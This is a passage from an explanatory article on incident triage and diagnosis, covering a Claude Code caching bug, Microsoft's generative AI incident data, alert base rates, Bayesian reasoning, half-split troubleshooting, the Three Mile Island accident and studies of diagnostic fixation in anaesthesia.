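# Incident triage and the diagnosis of early anomalies in deployed AI systems

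## What an early anomaly can and cannot tell an operator

Incident triage is judging, from the first signs of trouble in a running system, how serious the trouble may be, who should deal with it and how fast. Diagnosis is the search for an explanation of those signs. Operators of ordinary software have long done both, but deployed AI systems add two difficulties. A model can answer the same request differently even when nothing is wrong, and it reaches its users through many other components, any of which can fail.

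In spring 2026 some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, reported that their usage limits were draining faster than expected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a bug in session handling rather than to the metering, which was the natural suspect. On March 26 the company had shipped a change to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour idle. The change was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning from the session history once, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Anthropic normally keeps a temporary copy of recently processed text, a cache, so that the next request costs less. Requests with the reasoning removed missed the cache, and Anthropic believes these misses drained the limits. The same bug made the model forgetful and repetitive.

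The complaint about limits was an *anomaly*, an observation that departs from what the operator or the monitor expects, whether or not anything is wrong. Some of the people who complained may have worked more that week. An *alert* is a notice that a monitoring tool sends when a measurement or event meets a preset condition. A rule on the share of requests that miss the cache could have triggered one here. An *incident* is an event that the operator has decided needs an organised response. The *fault* is the underlying defect or condition, here the code that repeated a deletion, and a *symptom* is a visible effect of the fault.

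The draining usage limits were a *peripheral symptom*, a visible effect that appears far from the fault or suggests a different one. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the meter was counting correctly. The forgetfulness was closer to the fault but also misleading, because it made the model itself seem worse.

*Triage* is the first decision about how serious an anomaly may be, who should handle it and how fast. A company could reasonably have sent the complaint about limits to a billing team and the complaint about forgetfulness to the team that trains the model, but neither team would have been responsible for the defective code. *Diagnosis* means working out which fault or faults explain the symptoms, which took over a week here. *Mitigation* is action that limits harm, such as a rollback or a pause, and it doesn't require knowing the fault. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, but withdrawing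 the March 26 release would also have stopped the harm.

In practice, mitigating an incident is often separate from diagnosing it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. In its sample of severe incidents, code bugs were the root cause in 21.5% of cases, but engineers ended only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. More often they used an ad hoc workaround to relieve the symptom (22.4%) or reverted a recent change (15.2%), and in 19.7% of cases the service recovered without help. A recovered service is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found the fault. The sample may also overstate how well engineers diagnose incidents, because it includes only those with a detailed written root cause.

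### The layers in which a fault can lie

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed. The rest of a deployed system exists to run the model and deliver its output to someone. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, lists cloud servers, graphics processors (GPUs), tools, classifiers and users' interactions among the components.

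A fault in the weights comes from training, or from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, and it is present on every machine that runs the model. It is easy to suspect such a fault when the cause is elsewhere. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an error occurs while a model is being deployed, the surrounding code ignores the error, and an invalid model is left answering requests. To a user the model seems bad, but the defect is in the code that should have handled the error.

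The next layer is the inference software, which loads the weights and computes answers from them. At Microsoft, incompatible fine-tuning and inference code caused errors, which engineers fixed for customers in certain regions by reverting to an earlier inference engine. The hardware and the routing that assigns each request to a machine are beneath the software. Faulty GPUs can return gibberish. Engineers doing maintenance can leave far too few copies of a model running to handle the traffic, so users get slow responses. Infrastructure problems like these were the largest group of root causes in the Microsoft sample, at 27.2%, followed by configuration mistakes at 24.5%.

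The next layer is the product around the model, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's messages), the memory of earlier turns, the default settings, and the filters that screen requests and answers. Users can't easily tell whether a filter has wrongly blocked a harmless request or the model has refused it. The Claude Code bug was in this layer, and Anthropic could confirm at once that its inference layer was unaffected. The day after the company reset its users' limits, the blogger Willison (2026) also blamed the software around the models rather than the models themselves.

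Many systems now also use *agents*, AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell or a browser. Each tool can fail in its own way, and an expired password in one of them can make it look as if the agent has become less competent. When several agents are working, the operator may not have a complete picture of even a single moment, because communication delays prevent anyone from recording all the agents' states at the same instant, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

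Finally, Chen and colleagues attributed 14.1% of the severe incidents they studied to customers who used the service incorrectly, including one whose badly written queries drove up the processor load.

So an operator can tell little from an odd answer alone about where to look. Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, misconfiguration, defective code and misuse as possible causes of unexpected output, and these cover most of the layers just described.

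### Why the symptom appears somewhere else

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the source of the usual vocabulary for how trouble spreads through a computer system. A fault can lie dormant for a long time. When something activates it, it causes an error, meaning a wrong internal state that may later lead to a failure. Computation turns that error into further errors inside the component. If one of them reaches the boundary where the component serves another, the second component receives bad service, which acts as an external fault, and the process starts again there. The whole system fails only when an error reaches its boundary and makes the service that users receive wrong, and many errors never get that far.

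People notice a fault where its effects cross a boundary that someone monitors. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, gives the example of a slow database. Slow reads are a symptom to the engineers who run the database, who look for an underlying cause, but to the engineers who run the website they are the cause of a slow page. To tell whether the database or the network between it and the web server is slow, engineers need to measure the database's speed both from the web server and at the database itself.

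The choice of measurement can hide a fault. A web server can return a success code with the wrong content, and a monitor that counts error codes will not detect the fault. An average can hide a minority of very slow requests. In Google's example, a service with a mean response time of 0.1 seconds may still take five seconds to answer one request in a hundred. The gaps are wider for AI systems. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST report complained to Rao and colleagues that logs were scattered across distributed infrastructure and that they had no reliable set of right answers to compare outputs with. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, which is searching where data is plentiful rather than where the cause is likely to be.

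Where an anomaly first appears depends on spare capacity as much as on measurement. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bug makes an application send every request twice. The web servers go from 30% to 60% of capacity, and nobody notices. The database behind them was at 55% and would now need 110%, so requests queue up and an alert goes to the database team. Its engineers find a database that is working correctly but is overloaded. The symptom appears in the component with the least spare capacity, wherever the fault is. Google recommends monitoring how full a system is, which engineers call saturation, and notes that many systems slow down well before they reach full capacity.

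A usage limit meets both conditions because it can run out and is one of the few quantities inside the service that a subscriber can see. If each request in an affected session used more capacity than it should have, the excess was likely to show up there.

### How often an alert is real

Before asking what caused an anomaly, an operator has to ask whether anything is wrong, and intuition is a poor guide to that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor runs on a service for 100,000 hours, and the service has a real fault in 100 of them. The monitor flags 90% of the faulty hours and raises a false alert in 5% of the rest.

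| | Hours with a fault | Hours without a fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alert | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 alerts, 90 are real, or 1.8%. This is the chance of a fault given an alert, which is easily confused with the 90% chance of an alert given a fault. It is low because faults are so rare that false alerts far outnumber true ones, even though only a small share of healthy hours trigger them. If the monitor caught all 100 faults, still only 2.0% of its alerts would be real. Cutting false alerts from 5% of healthy hours to 0.1% would raise the share of real alerts from 1.8% to about 47%. An alert is still informative, since it raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 1.8%. An hour without an alert is informative too, since only about one in 9,500 contains a fault.

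This error is called the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson worked out its consequences for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 100 false alarms a day, some 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the staff to stop caring about the alarms. He based this on studies of power stations and factories, because nobody had yet run the experiment with security staff.

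Real monitors of AI services at Microsoft performed better than the invented one. Chen and colleagues report that 11.0% of the incidents monitors detected in generative AI services were false alarms, against 3.8% in other cloud services. They call this the false alarm rate, a term Axelsson uses for the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. On the Microsoft measure, the invented monitor would score 98.2%. Part of the difference probably comes from how the company sets its thresholds. One monitor in the study opens an incident only when more than 4% of calls have failed over the past hour. Such cautious thresholds can also miss real faults. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, although some of that gap may be because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

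An alert can reliably show that a problem exists while revealing almost nothing about its cause. *Incident Diagnosis in a Symptom-based World*, a guide the software company GitLab wrote for its own engineers, describes a tradeoff between two kinds of alert. Alerts on what users experience, such as errors and slowness, usually indicate a real problem, but they come late and the responder still has to find the cause. Alerts on suspected causes, such as a nearly full disk, come earlier and give the responder a specific place to look, but they are noisy because a full resource may not affect any user.

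### What a symptom adds to a diagnosis

Bayes' rule, the theorem behind the alert example, also shows how far a symptom should shift belief between rival causes. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the symptom = odds before it × (probability of the symptom if the suspected cause is at work ÷ probability of the symptom if some other cause is)

Suppose that an AI service goes down and the *on-call responder*, the person assigned to receive alerts and act on them, wonders whether an intruder caused it. The numbers are again invented. The responder estimates from past experience that the probability of intrusion is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. An outage is equally likely under intrusion, a bad release, a failed network link and every other cause under consideration. The ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of intrusion stays at 1%. Even a very expensive outage gives no reason to prefer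 one of these causes to another.

Then the responder finds an administrator account that nobody recognises and that no customer would have noticed. If such an account is 500 times as likely under intrusion as under the other causes, the odds of intrusion rise to 500 to 99, or a probability of about 83%.

That ratio of 500 depends on what the responder knows about this particular system. If an installation script sometimes creates accounts with unfamiliar names, the account might be only ten times likelier under intrusion, and the probability of intrusion would be near 9%. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, from the same handbook, argues that diagnosis needs both a general method and solid knowledge of the system, and that little can substitute for learning how the system works. The arithmetic supports this, since Bayes' rule supplies neither the ratios nor the list of causes. A cause that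 nobody has thought of gets no share of the probability, however well the symptoms fit it.

Counting symptoms does not identify their cause either. Ten services that depend on one failed database may send ten alerts within a minute. Multiplying the alerts' likelihood ratios as if they were independent would produce near certainty in some diagnosis. But once the responder knows that the database is down, the other nine alerts are expected and add almost no evidence about why it failed.

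A symptom is informative if it is much more likely under one cause than under the others, regardless of how large or alarming it is. Draining usage limits fit a metering error, a busier week, and a fault that makes each request use more of the limit about equally well. It would have been more useful to ask whether the drain began only after a session had sat idle for an hour. We would expect that pattern from a fault in how the product resumes old sessions, but not from a busy week or an ordinary metering error.

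## Laboratory troubleshooting and the Three Mile Island accident, 1950s to 1979

Much of the early research on diagnosis concerned military electronics. In the 1950s the American armed services paid psychologists to study how technicians repaired radios, radar sets and flight simulators, and how to train them to do it better. A technician starts with a symptom and a diagram of how the parts connect, and has to find the faulty part. Researchers came to treat this as a search through a known list of parts, in which each test rules some of them out.

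### Searching a list of parts

The half-split method applies this idea to a chain in which each part passes its signal to the next. *Systematic trouble shooting and half-split technique* (Miller, Folley and Smith, 1953) described it for the US Air Force. In a chain of 64 parts with one fault, the technician first measures the signal after part 32. If the signal is good, the fault is in the last 32 parts, and if it is bad, the fault is in the first 32. The technician then tests the middle of the half that contains the fault, and repeats the process. Each test halves the number of parts that could be faulty, so six tests find the fault. Checking the parts one at a time would take about 32 tests on average.

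Halving saves few tests on a short chain of parts. With four parts, it takes two tests, while checking them one by one takes 2.25 on average. *Half-Split Method of Troubleshooting*, a section of a US Army repair manual, warns that the time saved depends on the length of the faulty path.

Information theory extends the method to systems that are not chains. If pᵢ is the probability that part i is faulty, the technician's uncertainty, in bits, is

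H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For 64 equally likely parts this is 6 bits, one for each halving. The expected information from a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it:

expected information = H − Σ P(r) × H(after result r)

where the sum runs over every possible result r. For a truthful test with two possible results, the expected information is highest, at 1 bit, when the results are equally likely, which is why the half-split method tests the middle of the chain. Checking a single part out of 64 yields only about 0.12 bits on average, because the part is probably fine.

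In real equipment, some parts fail more often than others, and some tests take longer. Brule, Johnson and Kletsky (1960), in *Diagnosis of Equipment Failures*, included each part's probability of failure in a model of test sequences. Johnson (1960), in *An Information Theory Approach to Diagnosis*, proposed rating each test by its expected information divided by its cost. In an invented example, the first of the 64 parts is a vacuum tube that causes half of all failures, and the other 63 parts share the rest equally. A test at the midpoint would then yield about 0.82 bits, and checking the tube would yield 1 bit. If cost is measured in time, and the midpoint test takes ten minutes while checking the tube takes two, the ratings are 0.08 and 0.5 bits a minute. Johnson's rule therefore favors checking the tube first, though a technician who always does so may look unsystematic.

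In its simplest form, the search view assumes that the system has one fault, the fault stays the same during the search, tests cost nothing, and every reading is correct. Johnson's rule removes the assumption about cost. A single false reading can lead the search to the wrong part. Suppose the fault is in part 10, but the meter wrongly shows a good signal after part 32. The technician then searches parts 33 to 64 and gets a bad signal at every test, because the fault is upstream of all of them. The search ends at part 33, with five correct readings supporting the wrong answer. If each reading is right 95% of the time, all six will be right in only about 74% of searches.

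### How technicians and trainees searched

Czeh (1957), in *Studies of Complex Behavior and Their Relation to Trouble Shooting*, reviewed the early literature for the US Army and found no experiment that compared the half-split technique with any other. The closest was a 1956 report by Bryan, who sorted technicians by their first five actions on radio problems. Technicians using each of the four systematic approaches located more faults than those using the unsystematic one. Those who used the half-split technique, or who started in the middle and worked towards the trouble, needed fewer checks than the rest. But the men chose their own methods, so the better technicians may have preferred the better methods. Bryan could not sort the attempts at radar problems into the same categories.

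Other studies in Czeh's review examined factors that the search view leaves out. Saltz and Moore observed that unsuccessful troubleshooters got worse as their failures mounted, and a later experiment found that planning the approach first helped. Fattu and Mech had people find faults in a set of gears and then split them into three groups. One group read magazines, the second heard a lecture on the parts and their connections, and the third heard the same lecture plus advice on troubleshooting. The third group improved most and the magazine readers least. Berkshire gave repairers a step-by-step manual and colour-coded circuit diagrams. The manual worked so well that nobody used the diagrams.

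These studies mostly scored results, but Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø nuclear research establishment, wanted to know what technicians were thinking. *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (Rasmussen, 1969) describes a preliminary study in which he recorded technicians thinking aloud while they looked for faults in oscilloscopes, television receivers and other laboratory instruments. The technicians were known as good troubleshooters, and they knew the instruments as users, not as repair specialists. Across thirty cases, they reasoned much less about the circuits than an engineer might expect. Sometimes a technician remarked on evidence in the screen picture that was enough to identify the fault closely, but used it only to choose which subsystem to open. He then worked through routine checks, such as replacing tubes and comparing voltages with their normal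 values. Rasmussen had built obvious shortcuts into some cases, but the technicians still found those faults by their standard methods.

He did not conclude that they were bad at the job. A sequence of simple checks requires little memory or attention at any one moment and usually works. He warned the engineers who design displays, because they reason from the physics of a system and may assume that its operators will too.

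Rasmussen and Jensen published the full study in 1974. This line of work is usually taken to distinguish searching by location from searching by symptom. In a search by location (topographic search), the technician compares readings from one place after another with what is normal there. This can find a fault that nobody has seen before, since it requires only knowledge of how the system normally works, but it may take many readings. In a search by symptom, the technician matches the whole pattern of readings to a fault already known from experience or a manual. This can take seconds, but if the true fault is not among the known ones, the technician finds either no match or a wrong one.

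Laboratory experiments with simpler tasks showed how quickly people depart from the best sequence of tests. *Human Problem Solving Performance in a Fault Diagnosis Task* (Rouse, 1978) reported two experiments in which people looked for faults in networks drawn on a display. They fell further short of the optimal search as the networks grew larger. When the experimenter forced the pace, they seemed to turn to brute-force strategies. A computer aid that did the bookkeeping substantially reduced wrong diagnoses, which suggests that some errors came from losing track of earlier results rather than misunderstanding them. The networks were artificial puzzles, however, and a delay in diagnosis caused no physical damage.

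British researchers worked closer to industrial practice. In 1975, Duncan and Gray evaluated a fault-finding course for refinery operators. Two years later, Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan compared three ways of training people to diagnose a plant failure from the control panel. Some trainees only practised on examples, some also learned how the plant worked, and others learned rules for diagnosis. One such rule might be to locate the affected area of the panel first and then check the valves in it. The trainees who learned rules did best on new failures, while those who learned how the plant worked did no better than those who only practised. However, the study tested only trainees, and the instruments on their panel were reliable.

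Rasmussen's 1969 paper reviewed 29 serious accidents at nuclear installations between 1959 and 1965. He judged that in nearly all of them, the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known what state the plant was in. They had trouble working that out, especially after repairs or experiments had left something in an unusual position. He also noticed that operators tended to disbelieve an instrument when it indicated something rare and dangerous. He therefore recommended that displays include the primary measurements, so that operators could judge whether an instrument was working. He acknowledged that these judgements were subjective because there were so few cases.

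### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had two separate circuits of water. In the primary circuit, pumps drove water under high pressure through the reactor core, where it picked up heat. The hot water passed through two steam generators, where it boiled water in the secondary circuit to make steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which held water and steam, controlled the pressure in the primary circuit. The steam absorbed changes in pressure, so the operators' training stressed that the tank must never fill completely with water. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on the pressuriser opened and let some coolant out.

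Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the accident from the operators' point of view in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*. They worked for the Essex Corporation, a consultancy that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had hired for its special inquiry.

At about 4:00 a.m. water got into the air lines that controlled some valves in the secondary circuit. The valves closed, the main feedwater pumps stopped, and the turbine shut down. With less heat leaving the primary circuit, its pressure rose, and after about three seconds the relief valve opened, as it should have. The reactor shut itself down at about eight seconds. The pressure then fell, and at about twelve seconds the control system cut the power to the relief valve's pilot. This should have closed the relief valve, but it stayed open.

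A red light on the panel had come on with the signal to open the valve and gone out when the signal ended. The light showed the command, not the valve's position, but operators had learned to take a dark light to mean a closed valve. The valve was still open, and anyone who believed it was closed would look for the trouble elsewhere while the other instruments kept showing signs of a problem.

Within the first minute an operator noticed that both main feedwater pumps had stopped. The emergency pumps were running and their control valves were opening, yet the water level in the steam generators kept falling. Two other valves in the emergency lines, normally open, were shut, and a tag covered the lights for one of them. The operator found them after about eight minutes, by which time the steam generators had boiled dry. The plant had at least two unrelated faults, and a third, a failed valve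 in the condensate system, kept the shift supervisor and one operator busy for much of the first hour. Someone who assumed there was only one fault would attribute all the symptoms to the first one they found.

Meanwhile, at about two minutes, the pressure in the primary circuit had fallen far enough to start the emergency cooling pumps automatically. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising. It passed its normal upper limit at three and a half minutes, and the operators feared the tank was about to fill. At about four and a half minutes they shut off one pump and reduced the flow of emergency water. They kept the flow low until about 100 minutes into the accident.

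The level reading was correct, but it misled the operators because the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, where an opening can make the level rise while the pressure falls. Within about six minutes, water in the primary circuit was also hot enough to boil at the reduced pressure. Once steam had formed there, the pressuriser level no longer indicated how much water the circuit held, and no instrument measured the water in the core itself. The search view requires only accurate readings, but an operator also has to know what a reading means in the plant's current state, and nothing on the dial showed that the meaning had changed.

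A technician can leave a television set on the bench while thinking because its condition is stable. The reactor's condition worsened while its operators thought, and they made it worse by reducing the emergency flow based on the wrong diagnosis. The symptoms they had to explain an hour later were partly the results of what they had done four minutes into the accident.

Further tests also took time and attention. The relief valve discharged into a drain tank, and the procedure for a failed pressuriser listed the tank's pressure and temperature as main symptoms of a stuck valve. Those instruments were on a panel outside the main operating area. To read them, an operator would have had to leave controls he was working by hand, and the panel showed only current values, with no record of the trend. The control room also had 750 alarm displays, neither grouped by function nor ranked by priority.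 Each alarm took attention to read, and many had a common cause. Malone and colleagues considered the displays of no real use in those 150 minutes.

About an hour into the accident, the operators had several signs of a leak. The primary pressure remained low although they were adding water at the normal rate. The drain tank had burst its seal, and water had collected in the sump, the lowest part of the reactor building. The pipe behind the relief valve was at about 280°F, compared with 220°F behind the neighbouring safety valves. The operators expected that pipe to be hot whether or not the valve had closed, because the valve had been leaking before the accident and they knew it had opened at the start. The procedures did not specify how hot was too hot, so the reading was less decisive than it looks in hindsight. The operators' training and procedures both described a loss of coolant as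 low pressure together with a *low* pressuriser level. The plant was losing coolant but its symptoms did not match that description, which illustrates a weakness of searching by symptom.

The operators suspected that the water in the sump came from a leaking steam generator, because the level in one generator kept rising after they had shut its control valves. They isolated it at about 87 minutes, and the pressure in the reactor building fell slightly, which seemed to confirm the theory. An operator then sent more water to the isolated generator and let the other boil dry. Malone and colleagues think he probably used the wrong control, since the controls for similar pairs of valves were in opposite orders on the panel.

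The main coolant pumps had been vibrating since about 22 minutes into the accident because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The procedure required the operators to stop them, but the pumps were also carrying heat away from the core. The operators stopped two at 74 minutes and the last two at 101 minutes. They then tried to get the water to circulate without pumps, but steam in the circuit kept this from removing much heat, and large parts of the core seem to have been uncovered.

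At 138 minutes the crew finally took the difference in pipe temperatures as a sign that the relief valve might be leaking, and closed a second valve between it and the pressuriser. The pressure in the reactor building fell at once and the primary pressure began to rise. This was far stronger evidence than the small change after they isolated the steam generator, because two measurements immediately moved in the directions expected if the relief valve had been stuck open. The crew had closed the second valve too late to prevent severe damage to the core. Radiation alarms followed at about 150 minutes, and staff declared a site emergency at 6:54 a.m.

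### Operator error or a poor control room

Several early investigations named operator error as a significant cause. Malone and colleagues agreed that the operators had made serious errors and asked why. They reproduced the control room at full size with 280 photographs and had the crew on duty the morning of the accident walk through what they had done. Three important sections of the panel failed 91% of the applicable design criteria for displays. A short operator standing at the front could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. The operators had made about 800 changes to the labels.

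The training met every government standard, but only 5% of it took place on simulators, which Malone and colleagues considered the best way to learn diagnosis. It had not prepared anyone for a rising pressuriser level with falling pressure. They found little to suggest that the crew was unusually weak. The shift supervisor had the plant's highest operator score on the latest requalification examination, and the two control room operators whose scores were available ranked in the upper half. The interviews gave no evidence that fatigue or distraction had significantly affected the crew's decisions, though the effect of stress was hard to judge. Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors came from inadequate design, procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators. They made an exception for the two emergency feedwater valves, which somebody had probably left shut before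 the shift began, though nobody had established why.

The disagreement with the first verdict is partly about definitions. If an error that results from poor training is blamed on the training, few errors will be left to blame on the operator. But the classification also had practical consequences. An NRC report on the lessons of the accident had said that human errors, unlike design errors, could usually be corrected promptly. Malone and colleagues objected that a mistake caused by a misleading light will recur until someone replaces the light. They also had evidence that the control room's faults did not merely reflect the standards of the day. Two plants from the same period, Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, had panels that were planned around the operators' work and suited the operators better.

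The President's Commission on the accident took a position between the two. It called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned the incident into a serious accident, but it also listed failings in training, procedures, control-room design and learning from earlier incidents. It considered an accident of this kind eventually inevitable. Malone and colleagues said they fully agreed with the Commission, although their own report blames the operators much less.

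A later National Academies panel, in *Human Factors Research and Nuclear Safety* (1988), thought this broader explanation was still incomplete. The panel called the accident a fundamental surprise, meaning one that exposes a conflict between people's beliefs and reality and that existing knowledge may not fully explain. It judged that the industry and the NRC had usefully improved control rooms and procedures but had treated the accident as an ordinary surprise with technical remedies. The panel wanted them to study management, maintenance and regulation as well. For instance, an operator at Three Mile Island could not have known that somebody had left the feedwater valves shut unless he checked their indicator lights or the people responsible told him.

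According to the Essex report, people who came fresh to the problem made several of the correct judgements, including that the relief valve was open. This does not fit neatly with an explanation based on instruments alone, because they had the same panels and the same misleading light as the original crew. They also had two hours of accumulated symptoms to work from, so the comparison is not a fair test of that crew. Malone and colleagues nevertheless attributed the difference to expectation. The crew knew that the valve leaked and had come to expect trouble in the secondary circuit, and the newcomers did not share that recent experience.

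## Why experts keep a wrong diagnosis: research after 1979

After 1979, more researchers studied diagnosis in cases where nobody can stop the process to inspect it, such as a reactor losing coolant, an aircraft in flight or a patient under anaesthesia. David Woods worked on all three. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) brought together much of this research.

### Diagnosing a process that keeps running

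In a running process, evidence arrives one piece at a time, and the situation may change before the next piece arrives. People form a provisional view of what is wrong, act on it, and revise it as results come in. Their own actions cause some of the later symptoms, as happened at Three Mile Island.

Woods and colleagues describe a case from a coronary bypass operation. The anaesthesia team had set up five controllers, electronic devices that regulate the flow of drugs from bags into the patient. When the surgeons opened the chest, the patient's systolic blood pressure rose above 160, and a physician started one controller to give sodium nitroprusside, a potent drug that lowers blood pressure. The controller sounded an alarm. The physician found a closed valve in the tubing, opened it and restarted the device, which soon gave the same alarm. By then the blood pressure was falling and the drug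 no longer seemed necessary, so the physician switched the controller off, but the pressure kept falling, to below 60.

A later reconstruction found that somebody had assembled the controller in a way that let the drug flow freely, with only the closed valve holding it back. The controller detected flow by sensing drops. There were no drops while the valve was closed, and none once it was open because the drug then ran in a continuous stream. The device therefore gave the same alarm, apparently meaning "no flow", whether the patient was getting none of the drug or far too much. The off button cut the power but left the tube open.

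The physicians looked for a cause of the low pressure and ruled out the controller because they saw it was off. Its sensor hid the chamber where they would have seen the drops, an aluminium shield hid the emptying bag, and the tubes of the five devices were hard to trace. They also treated the low pressure with drugs that were ideal for counteracting an overdose of nitroprusside, although they did not know the patient was receiving one. They paid attention to the bags only when they were hanging a new one to give the counteracting drug. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

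Woods and colleagues call this kind of response disturbance management. It is mitigation without a diagnosis, and in an operating theatre it often has to come first, because stabilising the patient gives the team time to find the fault. But it competes with diagnosis for the team's attention. They might have asked what "off" meant if the falling pressure had been less urgent.

Sometimes the action itself is hard to undo. After an explosion aboard Apollo 13 in 1970, the flight director, Lunney, had to decide whether to close the valve that fed a second of the spacecraft's three fuel cells. Closing it would leave two thirds of the command module's power supply shut off, even if somebody later found a way to restore the oxygen pressure. Lunney repeatedly asked his controllers whether the pressure was still falling, and agreed to close the valve 79 minutes after the explosion. He later called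 this stalling. Nobody in the room knew that the explosion had already closed the valves on both cells, so the option he was trying to preserve no longer existed.

### Garden-path problems

In the 1980s Johnson, Moen and Thompson described garden-path problems, in which the early evidence strongly suggests a wrong diagnosis, and the evidence for the right one comes later and is usually weaker.

Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, describe a case in which an anaesthetist apparently believed that the volume of fluid in a patient's blood vessels was high when it was low. The patient, who was elderly and needed emergency surgery for a blood clot in the arm, had shortness of breath, swollen legs, and a chest X-ray that suggested fluid in the lungs. These are signs of congestive heart failure, in which the blood vessels often hold too much fluid. But the patient also had very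 high blood sugar and had been given a diuretic in the emergency room, and both make the body lose fluid in the urine. A drug given for high blood pressure then lowered the pressure much further than intended, from about 200 to 90.

The patient survived but had a heart attack at some point, possibly before the operation, so it is unclear whether the misjudgement contributed to it. Cook and Woods treat the case mainly as a failure to bring relevant knowledge to mind. Any anaesthetist knows the effects of a diuretic, but the signs of heart failure gave no reason to think about them.

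Bayes' rule shows why these problems are hard even for a careful person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that causes A and B start out equally likely. An early symptom is nine times as likely under A. Three later symptoms, independent of one another once the cause is given, are each three times as likely under B. Together the later symptoms favour B by 27 to 1, which outweighs the 9 to 1 for A, so the final probability of B is 75%.

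| Evidence so far | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Early symptom | 90% | 10% |
| First later symptom | 75% | 25% |
| Second later symptom | 50% | 50% |
| Third later symptom | 25% | 75% |

A perfect reasoner would therefore favour the wrong cause for some time. Someone who sets aside each later symptom because it is weaker than the early one will stay 90% confident in A indefinitely. Johnson and his co-authors thought such errors came from applying a method that usually works to a kind of problem it does not suit, rather than from ignorance.

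### Fixation

*Fixation* is keeping a diagnosis after evidence has appeared that should have changed it, so the reasoner in the table who still favours A after the first later symptom is wrong but not fixated. Woods and colleagues look for persistence over time and for opportunities to revise, which are cues that could have prompted people to rethink if they had noticed and interpreted them properly. The original diagnosis is usually a sensible reading of the early evidence.

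In 1990 De Keyser and Woods described three patterns in operators' behaviour. In "everything but that", operators consider many explanations but never the correct one, and they seem incoherent because they jump from one action to another without success. In "this and nothing else", they stick to one strategy, repeating an action or rechecking the same readings, often while remarking that it isn't working. In "everything is OK", they explain away several signs that something is wrong and do not react to them.

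The bypass case comes closest to "everything but that", because the physicians searched for the cause of the low pressure after ruling out the device responsible. They had good reason to rule it out if "off" meant that no drug could flow. Whether they were fixated depends on whether the bag, which a shield covered, counts as an opportunity to revise their diagnosis. Woods and colleagues warn that people judging a case afterwards can easily overestimate how noticeable a cue was.

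Reacting to every sign that does not fit would be a mistake, because many such signs are false alarms. Someone who switches attention at each one may never form a coherent picture of the situation, but may miss the reading that matters by never switching. In 1994, Woods and colleagues believed that researchers had largely not studied how people manage this conflict.

The research produced better evidence about what ends a fixation. In its data, ending one usually took a person with a fresh view of the situation. This fits what happened at Three Mile Island, where newcomers made several of the correct judgements. An organisation can try to arrange this by bringing in someone from a different background, having part of the team form its own view separately, or assigning a person to criticise the current diagnosis. Better displays may also help, especially ones that show whether an action is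 achieving its goal.

### Thirty-nine trainees and a blocked breathing tube

Jenny Rudolph studied how anaesthesia trainees search for an explanation, and her results suggest that the usual advice against fixation, which is to consider more explanations, would have been wrong for many of them. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes the study and a computer model based on it.

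Rudolph observed 39 advanced trainees in a fully equipped and staffed operating room with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. Each took over the anaesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her blood oxygen soon began to fall. The simulated cause was a plug of mucus that partly blocked the breathing tube, letting through too little air to keep her alive. Asthma, a collapsed lung and too small a dose of the paralysing drug were all plausible, but some of the evidence contradicted each of them, and treating them brought no lasting improvement. Rudolph tracked what the trainees said about their diagnoses, tests and treatments, and reviewed the video with them afterwards.

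She sorted them into four patterns. The numbers of diagnoses, returns and steps are averages.

| Pattern | Trainees | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps per diagnosis | Trainees who solved the breathing problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Jumping between diagnoses | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
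| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The stalled trainees had trouble forming any diagnosis and did very little. The fixated ones quickly chose a plausible wrong diagnosis and kept returning to it, repeating a treatment step instead of moving on. The largest group jumped from one diagnosis to another, which Morrison and colleagues call diagnostic vagabonding. These trainees considered more explanations than the successful group but abandoned each one before doing enough to confirm it or rule it out. Morrison and colleagues say that nine trainees diagnosed the blockage, although only seven solved the breathing problem, so two may have found the cause without dealing with it.

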